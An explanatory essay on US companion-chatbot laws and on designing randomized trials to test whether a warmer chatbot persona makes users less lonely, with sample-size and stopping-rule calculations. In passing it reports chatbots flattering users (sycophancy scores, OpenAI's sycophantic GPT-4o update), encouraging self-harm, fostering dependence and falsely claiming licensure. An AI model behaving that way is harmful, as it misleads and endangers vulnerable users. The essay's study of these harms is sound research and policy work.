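From July 2027, companies must also report each year to California's Office of Suicide Prevention, giving the number of crisis referrals their chatbots issued and describing their protocols. Like a count of how often Anthropic's crisis banner appears, this number won't show whether anyone got help. Companies can't add data on users' health, even if they have it, because the law limits the reports to the listed items. Lawmakers may have wanted to protect privacy, since the law also bars personal information from the reports.

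An earlier version of the bill, from July 2025, was stricter. It would have required reminders for all users, restricted techniques that encourage people to use a chatbot more, and made companies hire independent auditors. But the auditors would have checked whether companies obeyed the law, not whether users were better off.

### The rules spread in 2026

Twelve states had passed companion chatbot laws by September 2026, and nine of those laws take effect in 2027, according to *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026). Some go further than the laws in New York and California. Washington requires hourly reminders for minors and a protocol for spotting eating disorders, while Oregon requires companies to prevent chatbots from simulating romantic interest or emotional dependence with minors (MultiState, *Pacific Northwest States Pass Companion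 Chatbot Legislation*). New York is also enacting broader limits on how chatbots may behave with children (ABC News, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*, October 28, 2026). Companion apps in the European Union face disclosure rules under the AI Act, according to Mills.

Oregon's rule targets the chatbot's manner, which affected how attached people became in Kirk's trial. But that trial involved adults and found no difference in their health, so it can't show that the rule will make teenagers healthier.

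Tennessee has a narrower rule, which since July 2026 has prohibited AI systems from presenting themselves as licensed mental health professionals, according to Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026). This rule doesn't need a trial to justify it, because a chatbot's claim to be licensed is false whether or not the chatbot helps.

A California bill came closest to requiring proof before release, though of safety rather than benefit. It would have kept companion chatbots away from children unless the chatbots were not foreseeably capable of harms such as encouraging self-harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2025, fearing that it could amount to a total ban for minors, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Companion chatbots* (2026).

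### What did lawmakers know about reminders?

California's lawmakers were responding to cases in which people harmed themselves or died after becoming absorbed in conversations with chatbots. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Companion chatbots* (2025), a July analysis of the bill, describes several such cases. It also cites surveys, news reports and research on sycophancy, but no study of whether reminders work.

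An earlier analysis, the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Companion chatbots* (2025), presents the reminders as a way to counteract problems such as addiction and emotional reliance. New York Governor Kathy Hochul wanted notifications to interrupt people during long sessions, according to Flack Broadcasting's *Governor Hochul announces safeguards for AI companions* (2025). The Assembly committee also worried that people could mistake chatbots for humans.

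A reminder could plausibly help with that last problem. The committee cites a report about a Belgian man who came to believe that his chatbot was a real person before he died by suicide. But when technology companies objected that people rarely mistake general-purpose chatbots for humans, the committee replied that the bill was about emotional entanglement as well as deception. One of its examples was a woman who fell in love with ChatGPT after instructing it to act like a neglectful boyfriend. Since she wrote the instructions, she would have learned nothing new from a notice that ChatGPT isn't human. The committee's reply is a good argument for covering ChatGPT, but it weakens the case for reminders.

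The committee didn't explain why it chose three hours, either. It cites an average of about two hours a day for Character.AI users, and someone who spent that time in a single session would finish before the first reminder. In the trial by OpenAI and MIT, even the heaviest users averaged only about 28 minutes a day. The rule may be meant for the few people who talk to a chatbot all evening, who could well be the ones at most risk, but it can do little for everyone else. Some other states require reminders every hour for minors and every three hours for adults, according to MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026).

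### Could a reminder make a lonely person feel worse?

Linnea Laestadius, a public health researcher, and Celeste Campos-Castillo, who studies media and technology, argued in a February 2026 opinion paper that mandatory reminders that users are talking to a chatbot may be useless or even harmful. UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* summarizes their reasoning.

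Laestadius and Campos-Castillo point out that people in relationships with chatbots generally know they aren't talking to a human, and become attached anyway. Kirk's participants also knew they were talking to AI and became attached. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo add that people often confide in a chatbot because it isn't human and won't judge them or gossip. Confiding tends to make people feel closer, so reminders that a chatbot isn't human, which are meant to weaken attachment, could strengthen it.

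Their second concern is that reminders could cause distress. A woman whose only confidant is a chatbot may feel lonelier each time she is reminded that it isn't a person. The researchers fear that in the most extreme cases, a reminder that the companion can't be reached in this world could contribute to suicidal thoughts. They think the risk depends on the conversation, and that reminders may do less harm when the subject is less emotional. They call for research on when companies should send reminders and when they should pause them.

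The first argument is partly convincing, but a reminder at the right moment can affect people who already know the fact. Drivers who know the speed limit, for example, still slow down when they see a sign. The claim that reminders make people confide more is an inference from research on why people confide, and the fear about suicide is based partly on individual cases. The researchers have shown that the lawmakers' theory is doubtful, but they haven't shown that the reminders do harm.

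Part of their criticism applies better to an earlier bill than to New York's law. In Higley (2026), *Ask the expert*, Campos-Castillo says New York requires AI companions to say they are "unable to feel human emotion." That wording appears in the New York State Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Companion Models* (2025), a bill from March 2025. The final law requires only a statement that the user is not communicating with a human, which a lonely person may find easier to read.

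The FDA's advisers were divided about reminders too. According to their summary, automated reminders of a therapy device's role and scope could be helpful. But one adviser, Tom Maddox, argued that reminders alone can't keep people from trusting automated systems too much, and that regulators may have to limit what such systems are allowed to do. Another speaker noted that people often ignore frequent alerts.

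New York's law makes it harder to find out who is right. The simplest experiment would show reminders to a random half of a companion app's users and none to the rest, but the app can't legally withhold them from anyone in New York. The section on reminders also has no exception for emotional conversations, so a company that suspects it would be safer to pause reminders during them can't test that in New York once a reminder is due. The company can still compare different wordings, or hourly reminders with three-hourly ones. In California, it could also randomize which adults get the three-hourly reminder, since the law there requires that reminder only for known minors.

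## What evidence would support a claimed benefit before wide deployment?

The law rarely requires a chatbot company to prove a benefit, so a company that wants to claim one has to set its own standard of proof. The right standard depends on the claim. For example, a company that makes its default persona warmer would need different tests to show that the model now writes more warmly, that people prefer it, and that it makes people less lonely.

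| Claim | Evidence that would support it | Weaker evidence to avoid relying on |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "The model does X" | Tests of its behavior in short and long conversations, with and without a system prompt, in every app the claim covers | Single-message tests |
| "Users prefer X" | A blind comparison over several weeks | Thumbs-up ratings from a few days |
| "X improves wellbeing" | A randomized trial that measures wellbeing months later, using validated questionnaires | A survey of satisfied users |
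| "X is no worse than what users had" | A randomized trial large enough to rule out a harm that matters | A small trial that found no significant difference |

A validated questionnaire is one that researchers have checked for consistency and for whether it measures what it is supposed to measure.

Ibrahim and colleagues' study is a good but incomplete model for testing claims about preference. Participants tried three unlabeled chatbots in random order before choosing one, so neither a label nor a fixed order could sway the group's choices. But in Kirk and colleagues' month-long trial, the warm versions lost most of their early lead in engagement, so a company should both hide the labels and wait a few weeks before asking people which chatbot they prefer.

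### What prevention researchers ask for

Gottfredson and colleagues say every claim that a program works should specify the program, outcome, population, time and setting. For example, a chatbot company could write, "Among American adults who used our app at home, the March 2027 persona reduced loneliness after six months." That claim is specific enough for a trial to prove it wrong, unlike "our AI helps people feel connected."

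To claim efficacy, researchers must include a control group, analyze everyone they assigned (even those who quit), and report every targeted outcome they measured. They must also find no serious harm on any important outcome and follow participants for a reasonable minimum of six months after the program ends. *The efficacy-effectiveness distinction in trials of alcohol brief intervention* reports that the Society for Prevention Research's earlier standards, from 2005, required at least two rigorous trials with consistent results.

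To show effectiveness, a trial also has to take place under ordinary conditions, include enough people from each important subgroup, and find an effect large enough to matter in practice. The researchers need convincing evidence that their loyalty to the program did not bias the results. Ideally, in at least one trial, someone who has never been on the developer's team collects and analyzes the data.

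Under the last set of standards, a program should spread widely only after it has met all of these conditions, and researchers should keep evaluating it as it spreads. A chatbot company can't follow this rule literally, because its model needs some character from the first day. Gottfredson and colleagues deliberately set their standards above current practice and warn against using them as a checklist for a single study. The rule works better as a limit on claims. A company may have good reason to release a warmer persona before meeting these standards, but it shouldn't advertise the persona as good for people until it has met them.

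The standards say less about finding harm. Besides repeated surveys and direct questions about bad experiences, Foulkes and colleagues recommend three things for trials of school programs that would also suit a chatbot trial:

1. Recruit a large and varied sample, with enough people to study side effects and the reasons for them as well as the main outcome.
2. Test the parts of the change separately, such as warmth and flattery.
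3. Interview some users about what they found unpleasant or helpful, and publish the answers.

### How many people does a trial need?

In a trial with *n* people in each of two groups, the standard error of the difference between the group averages is √(2/*n*) SD. To detect a true effect of size *d* reliably, this standard error must be several times smaller than *d*.

How many times smaller depends on two choices. The first is the significance level. At the usual two-sided 5%, a result has to be at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. Call this number *z*₁. The second choice is the trial's power, its chance of detecting an effect that really exists. For 90% power, the true effect must be a further 1.28 standard errors from zero, to allow for bad luck. Call this *z*₂. Setting *d* equal to (*z*₁ + *z*₂)√(2/*n*) and solving for *n* gives

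*n* = 2(*z*₁ + *z*₂)² / *d*²

Detecting an effect of 0.2 SD with 90% power requires about 525 people per group, an effect of 0.1 SD about 2,100, and an effect of 0.05 SD about 8,400. Halving the effect quadruples the number of people needed. A trial with 80% power needs about a quarter fewer people, but it will miss a real effect of the expected size one time in five.

If researchers randomize whole schools or workplaces, they also have to multiply *n* by the usual correction for clusters of *m* people, 1 + (*m* − 1) × ICC, where ICC is the intracluster correlation. Kuyken and colleagues planned MYRIAD this way and aimed for 42 schools in each group. Their assumptions reproduce that number:

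1. They wanted 90% power to detect 0.2 SD. Because they had three main outcomes, they divided the 5% significance level by three, which raises *z*₁ to 2.39. The formula then gives 676 pupils per group.
2. Their multiplier of 3.36 raises that to about 2,270 pupils.
3. At 60 pupils per school, 2,270 pupils fill about 38 schools.
4. They expected to lose 10% of schools, and 38 divided by 0.9 is about 42.

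The ICC of 0.04 behind that multiplier was a cautious assumption. In the trial, the ICCs for the three main outcomes were between 0.014 and 0.019. With an ICC of 0.019, about 27 schools per group would have been enough. This helps explain why MYRIAD could exclude effects much smaller than the 0.2 SD it was designed to detect.

### How small an effect is worth finding?

The company has to choose *d* before it can use the formula. Choosing a larger effect reduces the number of participants needed, but a trial designed to find 0.2 SD would probably miss any realistic effect of changing a chatbot's tone.

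The best benchmark is a trial in which people stopped using AI assistants. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day, mostly for practical tasks, and randomly assigned them to go without AI assistants for two weeks or one day. Software blocked more than thirty assistants. Loneliness fell by 0.10 SD more in the two-week group (p = 0.03). That group also reported more in-person contact, and some participants wrote that they had asked friends or colleagues questions they would normally have asked AI. The trial found no significant effect on emotional state or broader psychological wellbeing.

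Participants knew whether they had given up AI, and all had been willing to do so for $40 a week, so the result may not apply to every user. But it suggests that using a general chatbot every day makes people slightly lonelier, at least over two weeks. If removing the chatbot changes loneliness by only 0.10 SD, changing its tone will probably do less, so a trial of a warmer persona should be large enough to detect an effect of about 0.05 SD.

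Even an effect that small can affect many people. If 10% of users score above the threshold for severe loneliness, a rise of 0.05 SD would push 9 more people in every 1,000 over it, by the same bell-curve arithmetic as for school programs. Among 100 million users, that is 900,000 people.

The benefit needed to justify an intervention also depends on the time and money it takes. Andrews and Foulkes describe the long-term effects of universal school programs, 0.07 SD for depression and 0.09 SD for anxiety, as trivial. A headteacher who has to find ten hours in the timetable may well agree. A new default persona takes no extra time from users and costs little to distribute, so a smaller effect can matter to a company. But the company shouldn't set the threshold alone. Users and clinicians should help decide how much extra loneliness is acceptable in exchange for more enjoyable conversations.

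### Testing for "no worse than"

A company often wants to change a persona for some other reason, such as making it more fun, and needs to know only that the change does no harm. It can then run a non-inferiority trial, which tests whether the new version is worse than the old one by more than a margin chosen in advance.

Suppose the margin is a 0.05 SD increase in loneliness. If the estimate is 0.01 with a 95% interval from −0.02 to 0.04, the new version passes, because the whole interval lies below 0.05. If the interval runs from −0.08 to 0.10, the version fails, even though the difference isn't significant. If the two versions are truly equal, the required sample is the same as before, about 8,400 per group.

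In Kirk's trial, for example, the interval for the effect of warmth on social health ran from −0.02 to 0.10, where a negative number is a harm. Warm versions would therefore pass if the margin for acceptable harm were 0.05 SD, but only compared with cold versions and over four weeks.

Sloppiness in a non-inferiority trial can hide a harm, whereas in an ordinary trial it tends to hide a benefit, which gives the company a reason to be careful. If half the people assigned to the warm persona never see it, the two groups will look more alike, and the persona may pass as no worse even if it does harm, so the researchers have to check which version people used.

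Small losses can also add up. If ten successive updates each make users 0.04 SD lonelier, each change is within the margin, but together they make users 0.4 SD lonelier. A company should sometimes compare its newest version with a much older one, not just with last month's.

### A trial of a warmer default

Suppose a company wants to claim that a warmer default persona makes adults less lonely. It invites a random sample of its adult users and tells them it is comparing versions of the chatbot, and that a version might make some people feel worse. It surveys those who agree to take part two times, two weeks apart, because with a single survey it couldn't tell a lonely person from someone having a bad week. A computer assigns them to a version only after the second survey. Kuyken and colleagues also recruited pupils before randomizing their schools, so that nobody could decide whether to join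 based on which lessons they would get.

The trial has three groups. The first gets the warmer persona. The second is a holdback group, made up of users chosen at random to keep the current default. The third gets a persona as warm as the first group's but no more flattering than the default. Kirk and colleagues found that average sycophancy scores rose from 37% with the coldest steering they tested to 89% with the warmest, so a trial with only two groups might not show whether warmth or flattery caused an effect. The company doesn't tell participants which version they have, though some will guess.

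The main outcome is the score on an established loneliness questionnaire six months after assignment, and the main comparison is between the warmer persona and the current one. Outside researchers send the questionnaires because people may give kinder answers to a company whose product they like. The researchers also ask about depression, anxiety, dependence on the chatbot and time spent with other people. They survey everyone again at twelve months, since the harms from The Guide, the mental health course in the AWARE trial, appeared only at the later follow-up.

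Before assigning participants, the researchers publicly register the main outcome, the main comparison, the smallest effect of interest and the planned analysis. They also name three groups that may be at higher risk: the loneliest fifth of participants, people with symptoms of depression, and the heaviest users. Guzman-Holst and colleagues reviewed school programs and found harm in some subgroups even when the average effect was zero or positive. Teenagers need a separate trial because results from adults may not apply to them.

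The number of participants follows from the formula and three adjustments.

| Step | People needed in each group |
| --- | --- |
| Detect an effect of 0.05 SD with 90% power | 8,400 |
| Adjust for loneliness at the start | 5,400 |
| Allow for 20% of the warm group switching to another persona | 8,400 |
| Allow for 40% of people not answering at six months | 14,000 |

Adjusting for starting scores reduces the number of participants needed, because people who are lonely now tend to be lonely in six months. If the correlation between the two scores is 0.6, the adjustment multiplies that number by 1 − 0.6², or 0.64. If a fifth of the warm group switches the persona off, the average effect falls from 0.05 to 0.04 SD, which raises the number again. The researchers shouldn't exclude the people who switched. Those people may have disliked the persona because it was bad for them, and without them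 the groups would no longer be comparable.

With three groups, the trial needs 42,000 people. Among the loneliest fifth, about 1,700 people per group would answer at six months, enough to estimate the effect on them to within about 0.05 SD. Showing that they respond differently from everyone else takes more than six times as many people as detecting an overall effect of the same size, so the company should invite extra lonely users if it cares most about that question.

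The outside researchers hold the questionnaire data and do the main analysis. The company supplies a record of which version each participant used but can't veto publication. Other scientists can apply to check the results on a secure computer, using data with names removed. Nobody outside the company needs to read the conversations.

### When should the company stop?

While the trial runs, the company's other users keep the current default. An independent committee looks at the results as they come in, because a product team that has spent months on a persona will be reluctant to abandon it. MYRIAD had such a committee, which reviewed two serious events among teachers, a death and a terminal diagnosis, and concluded that the mindfulness course had caused neither.

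The committee needs thresholds fixed in advance. These would be reasonable:

- Pause immediately if clinicians confirm that the warmer persona gives dangerous answers in a crisis more often than the current one.
- Pause after one or three months if the warm group is lonelier, either overall or in any of the three named at-risk groups, with a one-sided p-value below 0.01.
- Pause at the same two points if the share of people whose depression has got much worse is at least 1 percentage point higher in the warm group.

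The more often a committee checks for harm, the more likely it is to see a harm that isn't there. The second rule involves eight tests, so a harmless persona has up to an 8% chance of triggering it. If about 10% of people would get much worse anyway, the third rule adds roughly 3 percentage points. The combined chance of a false alarm, about one in nine, would be too high for a claim of benefit, but it is acceptable here because a false alarm makes people wait longer for a friendlier chatbot, while a missed harm could reach hundreds of millions.

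If the persona passes at three months, the company can start releasing it without yet claiming that it helps. The company keeps the holdback group on the old version until the last survey, and claims a benefit only if the six-month result supports one.

The researchers also need a plan for individuals who get worse. *Do no harm* (Foulkes and Stringaris, 2023) recommends that school studies follow up pupils who deteriorate and offer them help where necessary, and the same makes sense for chatbot users. Ending the trial is also a risk, because *Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026) reports that some people grieve when an AI companion's personality changes. The company should tell participants from the start that their version is temporary, and let them keep it for a while if the results give no reason for concern.

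### Too slow and too expensive?

A six-month trial need not stop a company from changing its chatbot's style every few weeks. The company only has to wait for the result before claiming a benefit. In the meantime, it can announce that a persona is "more conversational," which is true and needs no trial. Trials can also be shorter. Kirk and colleagues completed the calibration study, the month-long trial and the single-session study between April 4 and June 25, 2025.

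Cost is a weaker objection. Kirk and colleagues paid participants £12 an hour. At that rate, five 15-minute questionnaires would cost £15 per person, or £630,000 if all 42,000 participants answered every one. The twelve-month survey would add at most about £126,000. Staff and data systems would cost extra.

### What if people drop out?

Dropout is a more serious problem because the people who leave tend to differ from those who stay. In MYRIAD, pupils who did not supply data at one year had an average starting depression score of 15.5, compared with 13.1 for the rest. A chatbot trial could likewise lose its unhappiest users and miss any harm to them.

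Dropout varies widely between studies. In Kirk's trial, 91% of those who had at least one conversation with the model stayed for the whole month. In *Living with AI Companions*, only 439 of 1,182 Character.AI users answered a second survey about a year later, and 108 of those 439 had stopped using chatbots. A company that surveyed people only inside its app would have missed those 108, so researchers should contact participants by email or phone and pay them for each questionnaire.

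To limit uneven dropout, Zhao and colleagues asked the control group to give up AI too, but only for one day, so that both groups began with a similar request. Even so, 76% of the group that gave up AI for two weeks answered the follow-up survey two weeks after the experiment, compared with 66% of the control group. The reduction in loneliness was larger in that survey (0.16 SD), but the uneven dropout makes this result less trustworthy than the earlier one.

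Researchers can also calculate how different the effect on the missing people would have to be to change the conclusion. Suppose 60% of each group answers and the warm persona reduces their loneliness by 0.05 SD. For the true average effect to be zero, the persona would have to make the missing 40% lonelier by 0.075 SD. That is plausible, so a small benefit with this much missing data would remain uncertain.

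### What if users talk to each other?

Contamination is less of a problem than in schools because users can't easily pass on a chatbot's persona, so assigning individuals is fine for most personal accounts. But the persona's effects could still spread. If a warm chatbot leads Anna to call her friend Ben less often, and Ben is in the holdback group, Ben may get lonelier too. The trial would then underestimate the harm because both groups would have got worse.

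When users share a school, an office or a family account, the company can assign everyone who shares it to the same version, but the trial then needs many more users. Suppose the company randomizes schools, surveys 60 pupils in each, and finds an ICC of 0.02. The multiplier is 2.18, so detecting 0.05 SD takes about 18,300 pupils and 305 schools per group, before any allowance for dropout. Surveying more pupils in each school would help little, because the multiplier also rises, to almost 11 with 500 pupils per school. A company with a large school business might manage this once, but not for every update.

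### When does a new model need a new trial?

Trial results are most reliable for the model versions that participants used. To judge whether a result carries over to a later model, a company can test the old and new models on the same conversations and compare traits that might affect the result, such as warmth, flattery and how often each model encourages people to see friends.

A trial that tests a range of versions makes it easier to judge whether its results apply to another model. The typical model from 2025 scored between two of the versions that Kirk and colleagues had tested on people, so their results are a better guide to that model than to one that acts more eager to bond than any version in the trial. Models with similar scores may still have different effects, because they can differ in ways the test doesn't measure.

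A company could use the following rules:

- If an update changes only speed, coding or mathematics, repeat the behavioral tests. A new trial is unnecessary if the scores for warmth and flattery stay within the range already tested on people.
- If a new model replaces the old one but behaves much like it, keep the earlier claim provisionally. Leave a small random group on the old model for a month or two and check for early signs of harm.
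- If the model becomes warmer, more flattering or more inclined to bond than any tested version, drop the claim until a new trial supports it.
- If the company adds a voice, adds long-term memory, or opens the product to a new group such as teenagers, run a new trial before extending the claim to them.

The first rule depends on checking the scores, because a change unrelated to persona can still affect it. OpenAI's sycophantic GPT-4o update combined several changes that had each looked harmless. Memory probably matters less than one might expect, since Kirk and colleagues found that a model's memory of earlier conversations had no effect on users' health, though they tested it for only a month.

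### Changes that need no trial

Many changes don't need a trial. If a chatbot gives out a disconnected crisis number or explains how to self-harm, the company should fix it immediately, and a behavioral test can show that the fix worked.

A company doesn't need a wellbeing trial to make answers shorter, offer a sarcastic persona to people who choose it, or train a model to be honest, though it should still investigate reports of harm. It needs a trial when it claims that one of these changes makes users healthier or less lonely.

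### What developers have started to do

Anthropic came close to several parts of this design in 2026. It surveyed 2,192 Claude users in March and 624 of them again in September, and matched their answers to usage data (Faisal, 2026, *Anthropic Study of 2,000 Claude Users*). *Wellbeing and AI use* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that people's wellbeing tended to be more closely linked to how they approached AI than to how much they used Claude.

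The study can't show that using AI deliberately improves wellbeing, because people whose lives are going well may find it easier to use AI that way. Only 28% of the original group appear in the second survey, well below the 60% assumed for the trial above. At 28%, that trial would need about 30,000 people per group instead of 14,000. But Anthropic can already link people's wellbeing over six months to their use of Claude. If it had also randomly assigned some of them to a different Claude persona, it would have had the beginnings of a trial.

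OpenAI has experience with random assignment. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Better answers, broader thinking* described an experiment on more than 1,000 students, run with Bocconi University. Access to ChatGPT and training in causal reasoning improved their work on a real assignment in complementary ways. The experiment didn't measure the students' wellbeing, but it shows that the company can run a sizable trial with outside researchers. OpenAI's earlier trial with MIT measured loneliness but didn't compare default personas.

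On September 8, 2026, OpenAI also opened applications for $5 million in grants for outside researchers to study teenagers, with up to $1 million per project, according to SmarterArticles' *The Experiment Already Running* (2026). Reviewers were to consider whether a project could produce trustworthy findings, even if those findings didn't favor AI companies. This is a sensible criterion, and the money would cover several trials of useful size.

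The timing was less helpful, because OpenAI had announced ChatGPT for Teens three weeks earlier and planned to reach its last market, Australia, on the day that applications opened. Australian teenagers had to wait longer than others, but OpenAI did not choose them at random, and three weeks is too short to learn much about loneliness. Researchers can no longer compare teenagers who got the product at launch with a random group who had to wait, but they can still test new features or ask OpenAI to switch off an existing one for a random group of volunteers.
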